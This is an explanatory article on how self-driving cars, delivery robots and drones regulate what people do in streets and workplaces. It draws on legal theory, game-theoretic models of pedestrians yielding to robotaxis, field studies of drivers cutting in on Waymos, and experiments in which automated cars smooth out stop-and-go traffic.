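# How drones, self-driving cars and delivery robots shape what people do in streets and workplaces

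## How a machine can regulate what people do

People now share streets and workplaces with machines that steer themselves or are steered from a distance. Some are self-driving cars, including robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver. Small wheeled robots deliver food and parcels along the pavement (sidewalk), and police forces and property owners use drones and patrol robots to watch people. Those who live and work near these machines adjust by stepping aside, waiting, slowing down, dressing or working differently, or staying away. Some of these changes are side effects of a design that had another purpose, while others are the reason for sending the machine.

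In *Make Room for Robots* (2026), published in Issues in Science and Technology, Lina Moe and Clinton Andrews describe a delivery robot rolling towards pedestrians in Chicago. One pedestrian remembered its cameras and bright headlights and said "we instinctively got out of its way". Nobody had ordered the pedestrians to yield, and the robot was there to deliver food. Whether this counts as regulation depends on the definition. The legal scholar Julia Black calls regulation a "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others", and Gavaghan (2017), in *Lex Machina*, adopts her definition because it covers attempts by companies and private owners as well as governments. But an attempt requires an aim, and many of a machine's effects on a street are unintended, so describing them takes a broader theory.

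### Four constraints on a driver

The usual starting point is the American law professor Lawrence Lessig's article on regulating the internet, *The Law of the Horse* (1999). Lessig argued that four kinds of constraint govern behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture.

Drivers who go too fast on a residential street can be regulated in several ways. The council can use the law, by posting a limit of 20 miles an hour and having the police fine anyone who exceeds it. Neighbours can enforce a norm by giving speeding drivers disapproving looks. A toll can put a price on using the street. The council can also build a speed bump, which is an example of what Lessig calls architecture, the physical world as people find it, including the parts that other people built.

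These constraints take effect at different times. Police fines and neighbours' disapproval come after the offence, although a driver who has absorbed the norm slows down even when nobody is watching. The toll and the bump act while the person is driving. Lessig compares this to a brick wall, which stops people immediately. A driver's behaviour reflects all four constraints together, and they can conflict, as when a council sets a low speed limit on a wide, straight road.

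Lawmakers can also regulate behaviour through markets, social norms and architecture. Lessig gives the example of smoking, which a government can ban, tax, campaign against or make less addictive by limiting the nicotine in cigarettes. A government that licenses self-driving cars is in a similar position. The rules its officials write affect pedestrians through the car's physical design, such as its size and braking distance.

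Regulation by architecture, or controlling what people do through the design of their surroundings, is older than software. Calo (2014), in *Code, Nudge, or Notice?*, recalls that in 1951 New York City could not stop people stealing its litter bins by policing, and that its decision to bolt them to the pavement made the front page of the *New York Times*. Lessig (2006) described a software version in Second Life, an online world where landowners could keep other users out of the first 15 metres above their property. A pilot who flies too low over a real field risks a penalty, but nobody in Second Life could break the 15-metre rule because it was part of the program. The programmers had chosen the rule and could change it.

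A robot on a pavement brings that kind of programmed rule into physical space. A council must send a crew to remove a speed bump, whereas a company can change how every vehicle in its fleet moves by updating the software, and passers-by may never learn of the change. There is a precedent in consumer goods. Gavaghan recounts that in July 2009 Amazon remotely deleted purchased books from customers' Kindles because of a dispute over publication rights.

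### Rules that people cannot break

The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls the strictest use of design "technological management" (Brownsword 2019, *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*). It begins with a regulator who holds a view about what people should or should not do. The regulator designs a product, place or process so that people can act only in the approved way, rather than writing that view down as a rule. People then face the question of what they can do, and no longer the question of what they ought to do. The regulator may be a government ministry or a private body, such as a supermarket that wants to keep its trolleys.

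Brownsword borrows from the criminologist Pat O'Malley a scale of increasingly strong controls on speeding. At the soft end, a device in the car warns the driver. A stronger version sends a record of the speeding to a central registry. At the hard end, someone disables the car, or limits its speed by controlling the brakes or accelerator remotely. Only the hard end is technological management, because a warning or a record supports a rule that the driver can still break.

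Regulators already use machines that physically prevent people from breaking the law. Since 2012, courts in New Zealand have been able to sentence serious or repeat drink-drivers to an alcohol interlock, a breath tester wired into the ignition. The car will not start if the reading is above a set level, and the driver must give further samples at random times on the road. Drones can also be controlled through either rules or design. After an unauthorised drone closed London's Gatwick airport for two days in December 2018, some people called for a wider no-fly zone, and the government later extended it to three miles around airports. Others wanted technology to make such flights impossible. One way to attempt this is a geofence, a boundary on a digital map that engineers program a machine not to cross.

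People can resist a design more strongly than the rule it replaces. American officials once proposed cars that would not move until the occupants fastened their seat belts, and the Department of Transportation estimated that the system would save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year. Congress turned against it in 1974, in debates that treated the car as a private space. Design can also have practical drawbacks. A contributor to Cato Unbound, the Cato Institute's online forum, noted that speed bumps may cost lives by delaying ambulances, an example that bears on the larger dispute over whether traffic rules should be enforced perfectly. Brownsword (2015), in *In the year 2061*, nevertheless predicted that technological management would become a significant instrument alongside legal, moral and social norms, for purposes including health and safety as well as crime control.

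### Space, watching and orders

A moving machine can affect people by taking up space, by watching them, or by instructing and punishing them.

The most obvious way a machine can regulate people is by taking up space. A robot on a narrow pavement leaves less room for everyone else, and whoever sets its route decides who has to make way. People have long used vehicles this way on purpose. Brownsword cites Clifford Shearing and Phillip Stenning, who observed in 1985 that the vehicles carrying visitors around Disney World also act as barriers, keeping people out of places where the company does not want them.

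Watching people can influence what they do without physically stopping them. Calo contrasts a speed bump, which makes speeding itself harder, with a traffic-light camera, which makes it harder to run the light without getting a ticket. The camera's effect therefore depends on a rule, someone who will enforce it, and drivers who know or suspect that the camera is there. Lessig describes a shop where a guard writes down each customer's name and staff follow customers around. Shoppers would notice and could go elsewhere, whereas a website can track them unseen. A delivery robot falls somewhere between the two, because pedestrians can see its cameras but not what data the company keeps.

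Machines can also convey instructions and lead to penalties. The device in O'Malley's car warns the driver directly, and the version that reports to a registry starts a process that may end in a fine. An officer can speak to a crowd through a drone's loudspeaker. One machine often regulates people in several ways. For example, a patrol robot that blocks a doorway may also be filming. An obstruction visibly changes where people walk, but people who fear a camera may stay away, and their absence is much harder to count.

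Each channel can operate by design or by accident. Lessig's idea of architecture covers both cases. For example, a highway and railway tracks between two neighbourhoods keep residents apart whether or not the planners intended it. Black's and Brownsword's definitions cover only deliberate effects, so under them the Chicago delivery robot constrained pedestrians without regulating them. A person who objects to a side effect may find no rule to contest and no official who adopted one.

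A machine's side effects can also lead to new laws. Thomasen (2020), in *Robots, Regulation, and the Changing Nature of Public Space*, warns that lawmakers under pressure to accommodate delivery robots might ban loitering on pavements so that the robots can get past people without mishaps. The police would then enforce the ban against people who have few other places to go.

### How much the machine does by itself

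Machines called robots differ widely in how much people control them. A person flies a remotely piloted drone over a radio link and chooses where it goes and where its camera points. Software moves a supervised machine while a person, on board or at a screen, watches and can take over. A driverless machine has nobody on board and nobody steering from moment to moment, though staff elsewhere may answer queries the software sends.

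A driverless service can depend heavily on its remote staff. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire blacked out roughly a third of San Francisco, traffic signals included. Waymo had programmed its robotaxis to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, as state rules require, but the cars also asked remote staff for confirmation and sent far more requests than the staff could answer. Cars stopped in intersections and on main roads and hindered emergency crews. One emergency dispatcher who called the company spent nearly an hour on hold. Waymo later disclosed nearly 1,600 stoppages, and 64 cars had to be retrieved manually. Moe and Andrews point out that the vehicle code doesn't address hundreds of cars making the same cautious manoeuvre at once.

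"The machine regulates" is shorthand for a decision that people made in advance. People at a driverless car company decide in general terms when pedestrians will have to wait, as they write or train the software, and every car in the fleet repeats their choice. Nobody picks the moment at which a particular pedestrian has to wait. The phrase is most misleading for a remotely piloted drone, because it leaves out the pilot, whom a court could question. When an officer flies a drone over a crowd, the officer does the regulating and the drone is an instrument, like a patrol car. Someone standing on the pavement may be unable to tell which kind of machine is approaching, and so may react to all of them alike.

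### What kind of space it is

Moe and Andrews suggest that city officials ask what kind of space a robot occupies, what interactions it creates, and what infrastructure it depends on. The answers show which existing rules apply and where there are gaps.

A city block can be divided into private interiors, semi-public places, public rights-of-way and airspace. Product safety and liability law cover most of what a robot does inside a home or a hospital. A shopping centre, a campus or an underground station is semi-public because people may enter, but an institution sets the terms of access. That institution's permission may not satisfy the public. When the New York police tried patrol robots on subway platforms in 2023, people asked why the robots were better than cameras and what would happen to the footage. Streets and pavements are rights-of-way, which strangers share under traffic law,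 permits and liability rules. In the air above them, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls flight, while cities handle matters such as noise and landing sites.

Asking about interactions reveals differences that a map of spaces would miss. A companion robot serves one person who agreed to have it, while a delivery robot moves among strangers who did not, and a drone over a festival films a crowd. Moe and Andrews group warehouse robots with delivery robots and self-driving cars, even though a warehouse is private property, because they all enter the flow of other people's movement. Infrastructure matters because one failure can disrupt much else. A broken robot vacuum cleaner inconveniences its owner, but Waymo's cars relied on mobile networks and a small team of reviewers, and the shortage affected the whole city.

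Moe and Andrews take the space as given and look for rules that fit it. Thomasen, a Canadian law professor, argues that laws admitting robots also change the space itself, making it more or less public. She draws on legal geography, the study of how law and places shape each other. On this view, how public a place is depends on its physical form, its legal status, and the rules about what people may do there. A park legally open to everyone is less open to homeless people if the city forbids sleeping in it. She excludes shopping centres from her analysis because their owners can keep people out.

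Thomasen's main example is the airspace over Standing Rock, where in 2016 the Indigenous journalist Aaron Turgeon used a drone to film police violence against people protesting the Dakota Access Pipeline. The FAA then closed the airspace to the public, citing safety, but it still allowed police drones and granted a single exemption to a journalist. Thomasen argues that if the police and one reporter could fly there, drone flights as such did not make the airspace unmanageable. A few police flights are easier to coordinate than flights open to everyone, which weakens that inference. It doesn't affect her observation that a space drones had just made accessible remained legally public but was closed to almost everyone who wanted to film the police.

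In her account, how lawmakers treat a robot depends on what they think public space is for. Some see it as a communal square where people meet others unlike themselves, some as an orderly place that most people find comfortable, and some as state property that officials manage for a purpose such as keeping pedestrians moving. For example, an animal charity in San Francisco used a 400-pound security robot to discourage a homeless encampment near its building. Someone who values order could defend the patrols, but the city ordered the robot off the pavement and threatened a fine of $1,000 a day.

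Thomasen proposes that a robot's entry should never take priority over people's access to a public space, and that when a robot opens up a space, lawmakers should avoid giving that access to some people and denying it to others. She accepts that these principles can conflict, for instance when a robot that lets one person visit a place remotely gets in the way of people who are there. The first principle is also hard to apply strictly, because every delivery robot takes up some pavement. Her narrower working test is that a city should keep a robot out if admitting it would require laws that exclude people, directly or in effect.

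### Five questions to ask of any machine

Comparing a robotaxi with a police drone requires asking the same questions about both: what the rule is, who set it, how the machine makes people follow it, what evidence shows that people changed their behavior, and who can challenge it. The last question matters because, according to Calo, regulators who replace a law with a physical barrier rarely keep the safeguards that normally apply when laws are passed, interpreted and enforced.

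It is fairly clear how New Zealand's alcohol interlock regulates drivers. Parliament and a judge set the rule, which is not to drive after drinking, and the device enforces it through the car's ignition. The device logs readings and violations, but the log cannot show whether the driver has borrowed another car. The driver can appeal against the sentence. It is less clear how the delivery robot in Chicago regulates pedestrians. If there is a rule, it is that people on foot give way. Nobody adopted that rule. The robot's size and headlights made people give way, and the evidence for this is what pedestrians remember. Residents who objected signed a petition and complained to their alderman, the local member of the city council.

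## Pedestrians and drivers facing cars that always yield

The pedestrians in Chicago gave way to a robot, but researchers who study self-driving cars have mostly worried that people may stop waiting for the cars once they know that manufacturers program them to stop for anyone in their path. This could happen without anyone adopting a new rule, because people wait for cars largely out of fear of being hit, and a car that reliably stops removes that fear. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what someone else chooses, is one way to work out what pedestrians would do next.

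### The crossing game

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses the game of chicken to analyse how pedestrians and self-driving cars interact at crossings. In the game, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

A pedestrian and a car reach a crossing with no traffic light at the same moment, and each either goes ahead or yields. A side that yields loses one second. A side that goes ahead loses nothing if the other yields and the equivalent of U seconds if both go, where U is the time a person would give up to avoid the crash. The table shows these losses in seconds, with the pedestrian's first.

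| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian yields | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Pedestrian goes | 0, 1 | U, U |

If the car goes ahead with probability p, a pedestrian who also goes loses p × U seconds on average, while one who yields always loses one second. The pedestrian should therefore go if p is less than 1/U and wait if it is more, and the two choices are equally good when p is exactly 1/U. The same calculation applies to the car, so there is an equilibrium (neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone) where each goes ahead with probability 1/U. Both sides go ahead more often when U, the loss from a crash, is smaller. If U is 100, each goes 1% of the time and they collide once in 10,000 meetings. If U is 3, each goes a third of the time and they collide once in nine meetings.

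The game has two more equilibria, in which one side always goes and the other always waits. Most streets today are close to the one in which cars go and pedestrians wait. Millard-Ball (2016) wrote in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of his article for planners, that pedestrians usually yield even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and cannot rule out an inattentive or drunk driver. Drivers do not need to threaten pedestrians to make them yield. If a pedestrian considers a crash as bad as losing a million seconds, a one-in-a-million chance that the driver won't stop is enough to make waiting worthwhile.

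If the car is programmed to yield every time, the probability of a crash, p, is zero, so the pedestrian risks nothing by going ahead, however terrible a crash would be. The pedestrian therefore always goes first, and the car loses a second each time they meet.

Millard-Ball imagined a 2050 in which pedestrians cross wherever they like in a gridlocked Manhattan and children play basketball on residential streets. Cyclists ride in the middle of the lane, and self-driving cars cut in front of one another because each can count on the other to brake. In a line quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, he compared a passenger's ride to a trip through a street full of five-year-olds with no adults around. He thought the delays might push people towards walking and cycling. An account of his work reproduced in Boing Boing's *Game theory* (2017) suggests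 that people might instead keep driving themselves. Reading email on the way to work may not be worth the longer journey, and human drivers would keep their advantage at crossings.

The prediction depends on several conditions. The car must have room to stop, as Millard-Ball noted. Its maker must also want it to stop, and he expected the law to ensure this. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, reported that Volvo and Google had promised to accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles. The pedestrian must also know that no human is driving. In the model in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), pedestrians cross boldly in front of a driverless car but hesitate when they assume a person is driving. On a street where most cars still have human drivers, someone who steps out in front of a robotaxi must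 also consider the car in the next lane.

Engineers call this the freezing robot problem. A robot that stops whenever something is in its path makes little or no progress once the people around it learn that they can push in front. The same thing can happen between two robots. A passenger interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) recalled two robotaxis that met at a turn and blocked each other for ten or twenty minutes, while the screen kept showing that there was a car ahead. Both cars kept yielding, which is the outcome in the top left cell of the table.

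### Sequential Chicken

The one-shot game leaves out the approach, the several seconds in which people and cars adjust to each other as they come closer. If both slow down, they still have to settle who goes first. In 2018 the roboticist Charles Fox and colleagues proposed a model called Sequential Chicken, which treats the approach as a chain of small games.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, set it out as follows. The pedestrian is x boxes from the point where the two paths cross and the car is y boxes from it. On each turn both choose at once between SLOW, which moves them one box, and FAST, which moves them two. If both end up in the last two boxes together, each pays the crash cost U. Otherwise each pays only for the time the trip takes. The value of the position (y, x) at turn t, written V(y, x, t), is the pair of results the two players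 can expect from there if both play as well as possible. It is the equilibrium value of this game:

| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Car SLOW | V(y−1, x−1, t+1) | V(y−1, x−2, t+1) |
| Car FAST | V(y−2, x−1, t+1) | V(y−2, x−2, t+1) |

Each cell is the value of another position closer to the crossing, so the equation refers to itself. A computer solves it backwards from the positions where someone has already crossed or both have crashed.

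If both players are three boxes away and both choose FAST, they land in the last two boxes and crash. If both choose SLOW, they are two boxes away and crash on the next turn whatever they do, because the model has no option to stop. They are safe only if they choose differently. Neither has any reason to expect the other to slow, so each slows with a probability of about one half. Further out, slowing loses time and the danger is remote, so the chance that a player slows on any one turn is lower, and it rises towards one half as the two approach. Once one slows and the other doesn't, both go FAST for the rest of the way, and the one that didn't slow passes first.

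An engineer can also use the solution to program a car. The software picks SLOW or FAST at random with the equilibrium probabilities, so the car usually yields. The small chance that it won't gives pedestrians a reason to wait.

Researchers had tested the model on people before, first with board games and then with participants walking towards each other or facing simulated vehicles in virtual reality. It fitted their behaviour each time, but the fitted penalty for a crash was lower than anyone would expect in a real street. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), a review of the field, describes early laboratory versions that needed only a single number to fit the model to the players.

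### Twenty-seven people and a slow vehicle

Soni and Fox were the first to try it with a real self-driving vehicle. They asked 27 volunteers to each cross the path of OpenPodcar2, a one-passenger research vehicle, 20 times. Its software played Sequential Chicken with U set to 100 seconds. Soni and Fox told the volunteers in writing that the vehicle, like a human driver, would sometimes let them pass and sometimes try to pass in front.

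Because the experiment could not risk hitting a participant, the firmware limited the vehicle to 0.2 metres per second (0.7 km/h). To match, the volunteers had to put one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking speed. A person in the vehicle held down a switch that cut the motors when released. If that person had to abort a crossing, the volunteer counted as "dead" and the crossing as failed.

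Out of 5,773 recorded data points, Soni and Fox kept the 572 in which vehicle and pedestrian were on course to collide. The pedestrian crossed first in 57% of them, and the vehicle in 43%. In about a quarter, the pedestrian slowed at once. These figures tell us little about who would cross first in a street, because the experimenter adjusted the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to produce as many close contests as possible. The vehicle started closer if the pedestrian had crossed first and further back if the vehicle had, which pushes the result towards an even split.

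The pattern of yielding is more informative. Almost nobody had yielded four metres from the crossing point, almost everybody had by the time they reached it, and the curve in between followed the model closely. In the model, people who had not yet yielded by the last metre did so about half the time, whereas in the experiment nearly all of them did. Few people got that close without yielding, so the mismatch affects few cases.

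The model best fitted the data when it treated a crash as equivalent to a 3-second delay. In the one-shot game, that is the value at which both sides barge ahead a third of the time. Being run over by a car is far worse than a 3-second delay, but the experiment's safety limits explain much of the low value. At the vehicle's low speed a collision would hardly have hurt, and the volunteers knew that someone could stop it. The model also counts a crash whenever both sides are in the same box, which includes near misses. Soni and Fox suggest that the value partly reflects the volunteers' dislike of having their personal space invaded. The experiment therefore came closer to measuring how much people want to avoid an uncomfortable moment beside a slow machine than how much they want to avoid a crash.

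Three of the 540 crossings ended in an emergency stop. The volunteers involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the person with the switch, and that they would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Three stops prove little, but in those crossings the volunteers walked straight at the vehicle when they had the strongest reason to believe it would stop whatever they did.

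### Drivers who cut in

Other drivers can also exploit a yielding car, and they are easier to study than pedestrians because self-driving cars record the traffic around them. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used 25,906 scenes from recordings that Waymo publishes for researchers, each about nine seconds long and filmed on highways and main roads. A detector written for the study picked out every time a human driver changed lanes into the space in front of another vehicle. It found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of human-driven cars within 75 metres of it. Both groups came from the same scenes, which rules out many differences in place and weather.

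Drivers who pulled in ahead of a Waymo left a median gap of 7.58 metres between their rear bumper and the front of the Waymo, compared with 9.57 metres when they pulled in ahead of other cars. When Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases with similar speeds, the difference was still about 1.7 metres. It is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, with a standardised effect size (Cohen's d) of −0.22, where researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If you picked one cut-in of each kind at random, the gap in front of the Waymo would be shorter about 57 times in 100.

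The most dangerous cut-ins, those with gaps under 5 metres, did not follow the pattern. They made up 9.1% of cut-ins in front of the Waymo and 14.4% of those in front of human drivers. If drivers were taking full advantage of the Waymo's yielding, one would expect its share to be higher. Drivers cutting in front of the Waymo also tended to be going faster than it, by a median of 6.9 kilometres an hour. Alhuraish and colleagues take this as a sign that the drivers expected the car to make room. But a faster car pulls away from the one behind it, so the short gap was usually growing, and many of these drivers may simply have been overtaking a slow car.

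Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter gaps. Drivers may deliberately take a gap they would refuse in front of a human because they know the Waymo won't speed up or sound its horn to keep them out. Or they may have learned that it brakes smoothly and adjusted their sense of what is safe, without meaning to take advantage of it. The recordings can't distinguish between the two because they show only how the cars moved, not what drivers were thinking. The Waymo also keeps a longer distance from the car ahead than most people do, which changes the gaps available to other drivers.

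Three earlier studies that they cite help a little. A 2022 field experiment, led by a different researcher named Soni, found that people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when they met an automated vehicle, and its authors put this down to exploitation. Rahmati and colleagues (2019) and Wen and colleagues (2022) also found people driving closer behind a self-driving car than behind a human one, and with more variation in speed. For those two results exploitation is an odd explanation, because a driver gains nothing from the car in front being willing to yield. It makes more sense that people follow closely because they expect it not to brake without reason, which is trust and not bullying. (Engineers have also used self-driving cars to influence the drivers behind them on purpose, in order to smooth out traffic jams.)

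Some drivers admit to exploiting self-driving cars' readiness to yield. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* reported a video by Riley Rojas, who said of stop signs that "even if it's not my right of way, I'll still go first", because she knows the car will stop. Deng and He interviewed 18 people who had recently used robotaxis in China. One, who had ridden in Wuhan, said drivers there won't necessarily yield and that the robotaxi was "braking hard all the time" as they overtook or changed lanes. Another, from Guangzhou, said other cars dare to cut in because the robotaxi won't compete for its lane, and that nobody in a hurry would choose one. The passengers were all in their late teens or twenties, and the one from Wuhan had taken a single ride. None of them could compare how often the same drivers cut in on ordinary taxis.

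### Pedestrians and a more assertive Waymo

The evidence on pedestrians is thinner, and not all of it fits the game's prediction. In late 2024 the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested Waymo's cars at a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that more than a dozen drove past him in one week without stopping. Fowler would take a step off the kerb and then pause to see what the car did. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a person means to cross, such as forward movement, and may not stop if cars alongside don't. Fowler answered that California law requires a stop for anyone in a crosswalk. In the terms of the game, his pause signalled that he might yield, and the cars acted on that signal.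 A bolder pedestrian might have got a different result, but Fowler did not test that.

Waymo has since changed how its cars drive, trying to make them "confidently assertive", according to *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). Chris Ludwick, a senior product manager at Waymo, said the change was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One passenger, Jennifer Jeffries, told Bindley that she used to avoid Waymos for trips downtown after being stuck for minutes behind a double-parked car, but now finds them as agile as an Uber. Marc Schreiber was in a crosswalk when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. He guessed that someone had changed the programming. William Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, saw a Waymo creep forward before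 a pedestrian had finished crossing, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*.

Schreiber's moment of alarm is the kind of small penalty that Soni and Fox think could replace the threat of a crash, although Waymo has not described its aim that way. The company had in effect changed the rules for how he crosses the street, and he found out from the way the car moved.

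These reports don't show whether the more assertive style reduces exploitation, because none compared how often people stepped out before and after the change. The cut-in study can't settle it either, because its dataset was introduced in a 2021 paper and its drivers were mostly reacting to the older, more timid Waymo. Impressions from the street conflict. In Austin, where Rojas goes first at stop signs, other residents complain online that Waymos now run them. Months after the assertive style appeared, readers in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) still described cars that freeze at minor obstacles and hold up traffic. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) recorded evidence of both "vehicle hesitancy" and unexpected manoeuvres. A car can evidently be too timid in one situation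 and too bold in another. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a study of robots in transit spaces, cites earlier video research in which self-driving cars seemed to be waiting for another car and then set off just as it did. Such behaviour gives people no reliable way to predict who will go first.

None of this evidence shows exploitation on the scale Millard-Ball described, with pedestrians crossing at will and traffic seizing up. Some people in San Francisco have abused the cars' caution for fun. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) describes a late-night crowd in the Marina District that cheered as men climbed on a Waymo, with three of the cars stalled at one point. This is different from routinely crossing in front of a car to save time. *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an opinion piece from Changing Lanes, predicts that everyday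 exploitation will build up gradually as pedestrians learn to cross mid-block, cyclists stop checking before they merge and delivery drivers double-park in front of robotaxis. That would require streets where most cars yield, which no city in these studies has yet.

Some evidence suggests that pedestrians think as the game assumes. Ye, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Wait or cross?*, showed 603 people virtual-reality videos of automated truck convoys and asked when they would cross. Those who trusted the trucks more thought crossing less risky, and perceived risk had the strongest influence on the gap people accepted. Hulse, in *Pedestrians perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing*, compares Millard-Ball's argument to the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 claim that people respond to safety measures by taking more risks, which cancels some of the benefit.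 If that happens here, the first sign should be more people crossing in front of robotaxis than in front of ordinary cars at the same crossings, which someone could count.

### Ways to make people wait

If the prediction comes true, one remedy is to give the car a small chance of not yielding, as in Sequential Chicken. In theory, that chance can be tiny. If pedestrians consider a crash as bad as losing a million seconds, the car needs to go ahead in only one in a million contested meetings, and two players who both follow the equilibrium would collide once in a trillion. But a child who runs out without looking isn't following the equilibrium, so the chance of a collision is one in a million, and a large fleet has a great many meetings. In August 2026 a two-year-old fell while crossing a San Francisco street with her father. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*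 (Maxwell, 2026) reports his account that a Waymo stopped within 13 feet of her, and the company's statement that it would not have hit her. No one would want the car to have had even a tiny random chance of not yielding there.

A human driver's lapse is also an accident, whereas a programmed refusal to stop is a written policy that a court could ask to see. Soni and Fox cite theoretical work suggesting that the threat of a crash may be unnecessary if the car can make people wait by coming uncomfortably close. That would still favour whoever has the bigger machine. In an extension of the model for players of unequal strength, the stronger one yields less and wins more often, while the weaker one yields as much as before. Coming that close would also frighten people who were crossing lawfully, as happened to Schreiber. Bindley reports that Waymo's cars have had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes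 than human drivers, but that figure covers all 100 million of their driverless miles, so it doesn't show what harm the assertive style does.

To deal with cut-ins, Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars could leave at least two metres of extra space in front, or vary their behaviour a little so that drivers can't count on it. Extra space keeps a car safer when someone cuts in, but it also makes cutting in more tempting.

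Cities could change the street instead. Millard-Ball described how they could keep traffic moving by removing crosswalks, putting fences between the pavement and the road, and stepping up enforcement against jaywalking. Fences would stop people from stepping into the road, but they would restrict where people can walk in order to keep cars moving quickly. Arnold, a transport researcher in Sydney, objected in *Driverless cars on collision course* (2018) that such measures would push aside healthy forms of travel, and he compared them with the arrival of jaywalking laws a century earlier.

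People on foot in American cities crossed streets where they pleased until cars began to kill large numbers of them. "Jay" was slang for a country person who didn't know how to behave in town, and in the 1910s and 1920s motoring interests promoted the word "jaywalker" for people who crossed in the wrong place. *The Waymo Problem*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, makes the critics' case that the car industry used the word to shift blame from its machines to the people they hit. The post argues that this pattern is returning. When a Waymo struck a student near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, police pointed out that the child had been outside the crosswalk.

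California has largely given up enforcing jaywalking laws, so enforcing them for the sake of self-driving cars would reverse its policy. Since 2023, the state's Freedom to Walk Act has barred police from stopping people simply for crossing mid-block, unless there is an immediate danger of a collision. Supporters of the law had cited figures showing that officers ticketed Black pedestrians disproportionately. The exception would not help robotaxi companies much, because the more reliably their cars stop, the harder it is to say that someone who steps in front of one is in danger.

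Millard-Ball's other option was to accept the result, give the busiest streets to pedestrians and move drop-off points to the edge of the district. This restricts pedestrians the least, but if a city does it while most cars still have human drivers, the change will be imposed on those drivers too.

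## Self-driving cars used to smooth traffic jams

Some traffic engineers, unlike Waymo, have put self-driving cars on the road to change how other people drive. Their cars hold a steady speed in heavy traffic so that the people behind them also drive more steadily and burn less fuel.

### Jams without an obstacle

Traffic on a crowded highway can slow to a crawl and speed up again without a crash, roadworks or junction to cause it. Engineers call this a stop-and-go wave, or phantom jam. It can start when one driver eases off the accelerator. The driver behind reacts a moment late, finds the gap too short and brakes. The next driver brakes harder, and so on until somebody further back has to stop. Cars leave the front of the jam while others join the rear, so the jam moves backwards along the road, against the direction of traffic.

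In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues reported an experiment in which about 20 people drove round a single-lane ring, each following the car in front. Stop-and-go waves formed even though the ring had no junctions or narrow stretches. Above a certain density of cars, small disturbances grow instead of fading.

### How one steady car absorbs a wave

Suppose a car in such a wave drives at 10 metres per second for 10 seconds and then at 5 for another 10. An ordinary driver behind it speeds up and slows down with it. A driver who holds the average speed, 7.5 metres per second, covers the same 150 metres in the same 20 seconds without braking. The gap in front of this driver grows by 25 metres in the first 10 seconds and shrinks by 25 metres in the next 10. The drivers behind then have no reason to brake either.

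To hold a steady speed through stop-and-go traffic, a self-driving car needs a gap ahead long enough that it doesn't run out when the traffic in front slows. If that traffic alternates between 40 seconds at 15 metres per second and 40 seconds at 5, a car driving at a steady 10 must let the gap grow by 200 metres during the fast phase. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a real highway may require a gap of up to 0.2 miles, or about 320 metres.

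A car holding a steady speed also needs a rule for when to slow down, because it may get too close to the car ahead. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) wrote one called FollowerStopper in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*. An operator sets a target speed, and the software compares the gap ahead with three thresholds. If the gap is longer than all three, the car drives at the target speed. If it is between the longest and middle thresholds, the car drives at a speed between the target and that of the car ahead. If it is between the middle and shortest thresholds, the car drives slower than the car ahead, and if it is below the shortest, the car stops.

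The thresholds start at 4.5, 5.25 and 6 metres and lengthen with the square of the closing speed. If the car is travelling at its target of 7.5 metres per second and the car ahead has slowed to 4.5, the gap is closing at 3 metres per second and the thresholds are 7.5, 9.75 and 15 metres. At a gap of 20 metres, the car keeps to 7.5 metres per second. At 12 metres, the rule gives 4.5 + 3 × (12 − 9.75)/(15 − 9.75), or about 5.8 metres per second. At 9 metres, it gives 4.5 × (9 − 7.5)/(9.75 − 7.5), or 3 metres per second.

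### Twenty-one cars on a ring

Stern and colleagues tried this on a circular track with a circumference of 260 metres, copying Sugiyama's set-up. They used 21 cars in two tests and 22 in the third. In each test they controlled the speed of one car while a person steered it, and University of Arizona employees drove the others. They let each wave run for at least 45 seconds before switching to the steady style of driving. The table compares the period when the wave first appeared with the best period under control.

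| Who set the controlled car's speed | Fuel, litres per 100 km | Hard braking, per car per km | Cars passing per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with a target from an observer | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| A trained human driver | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
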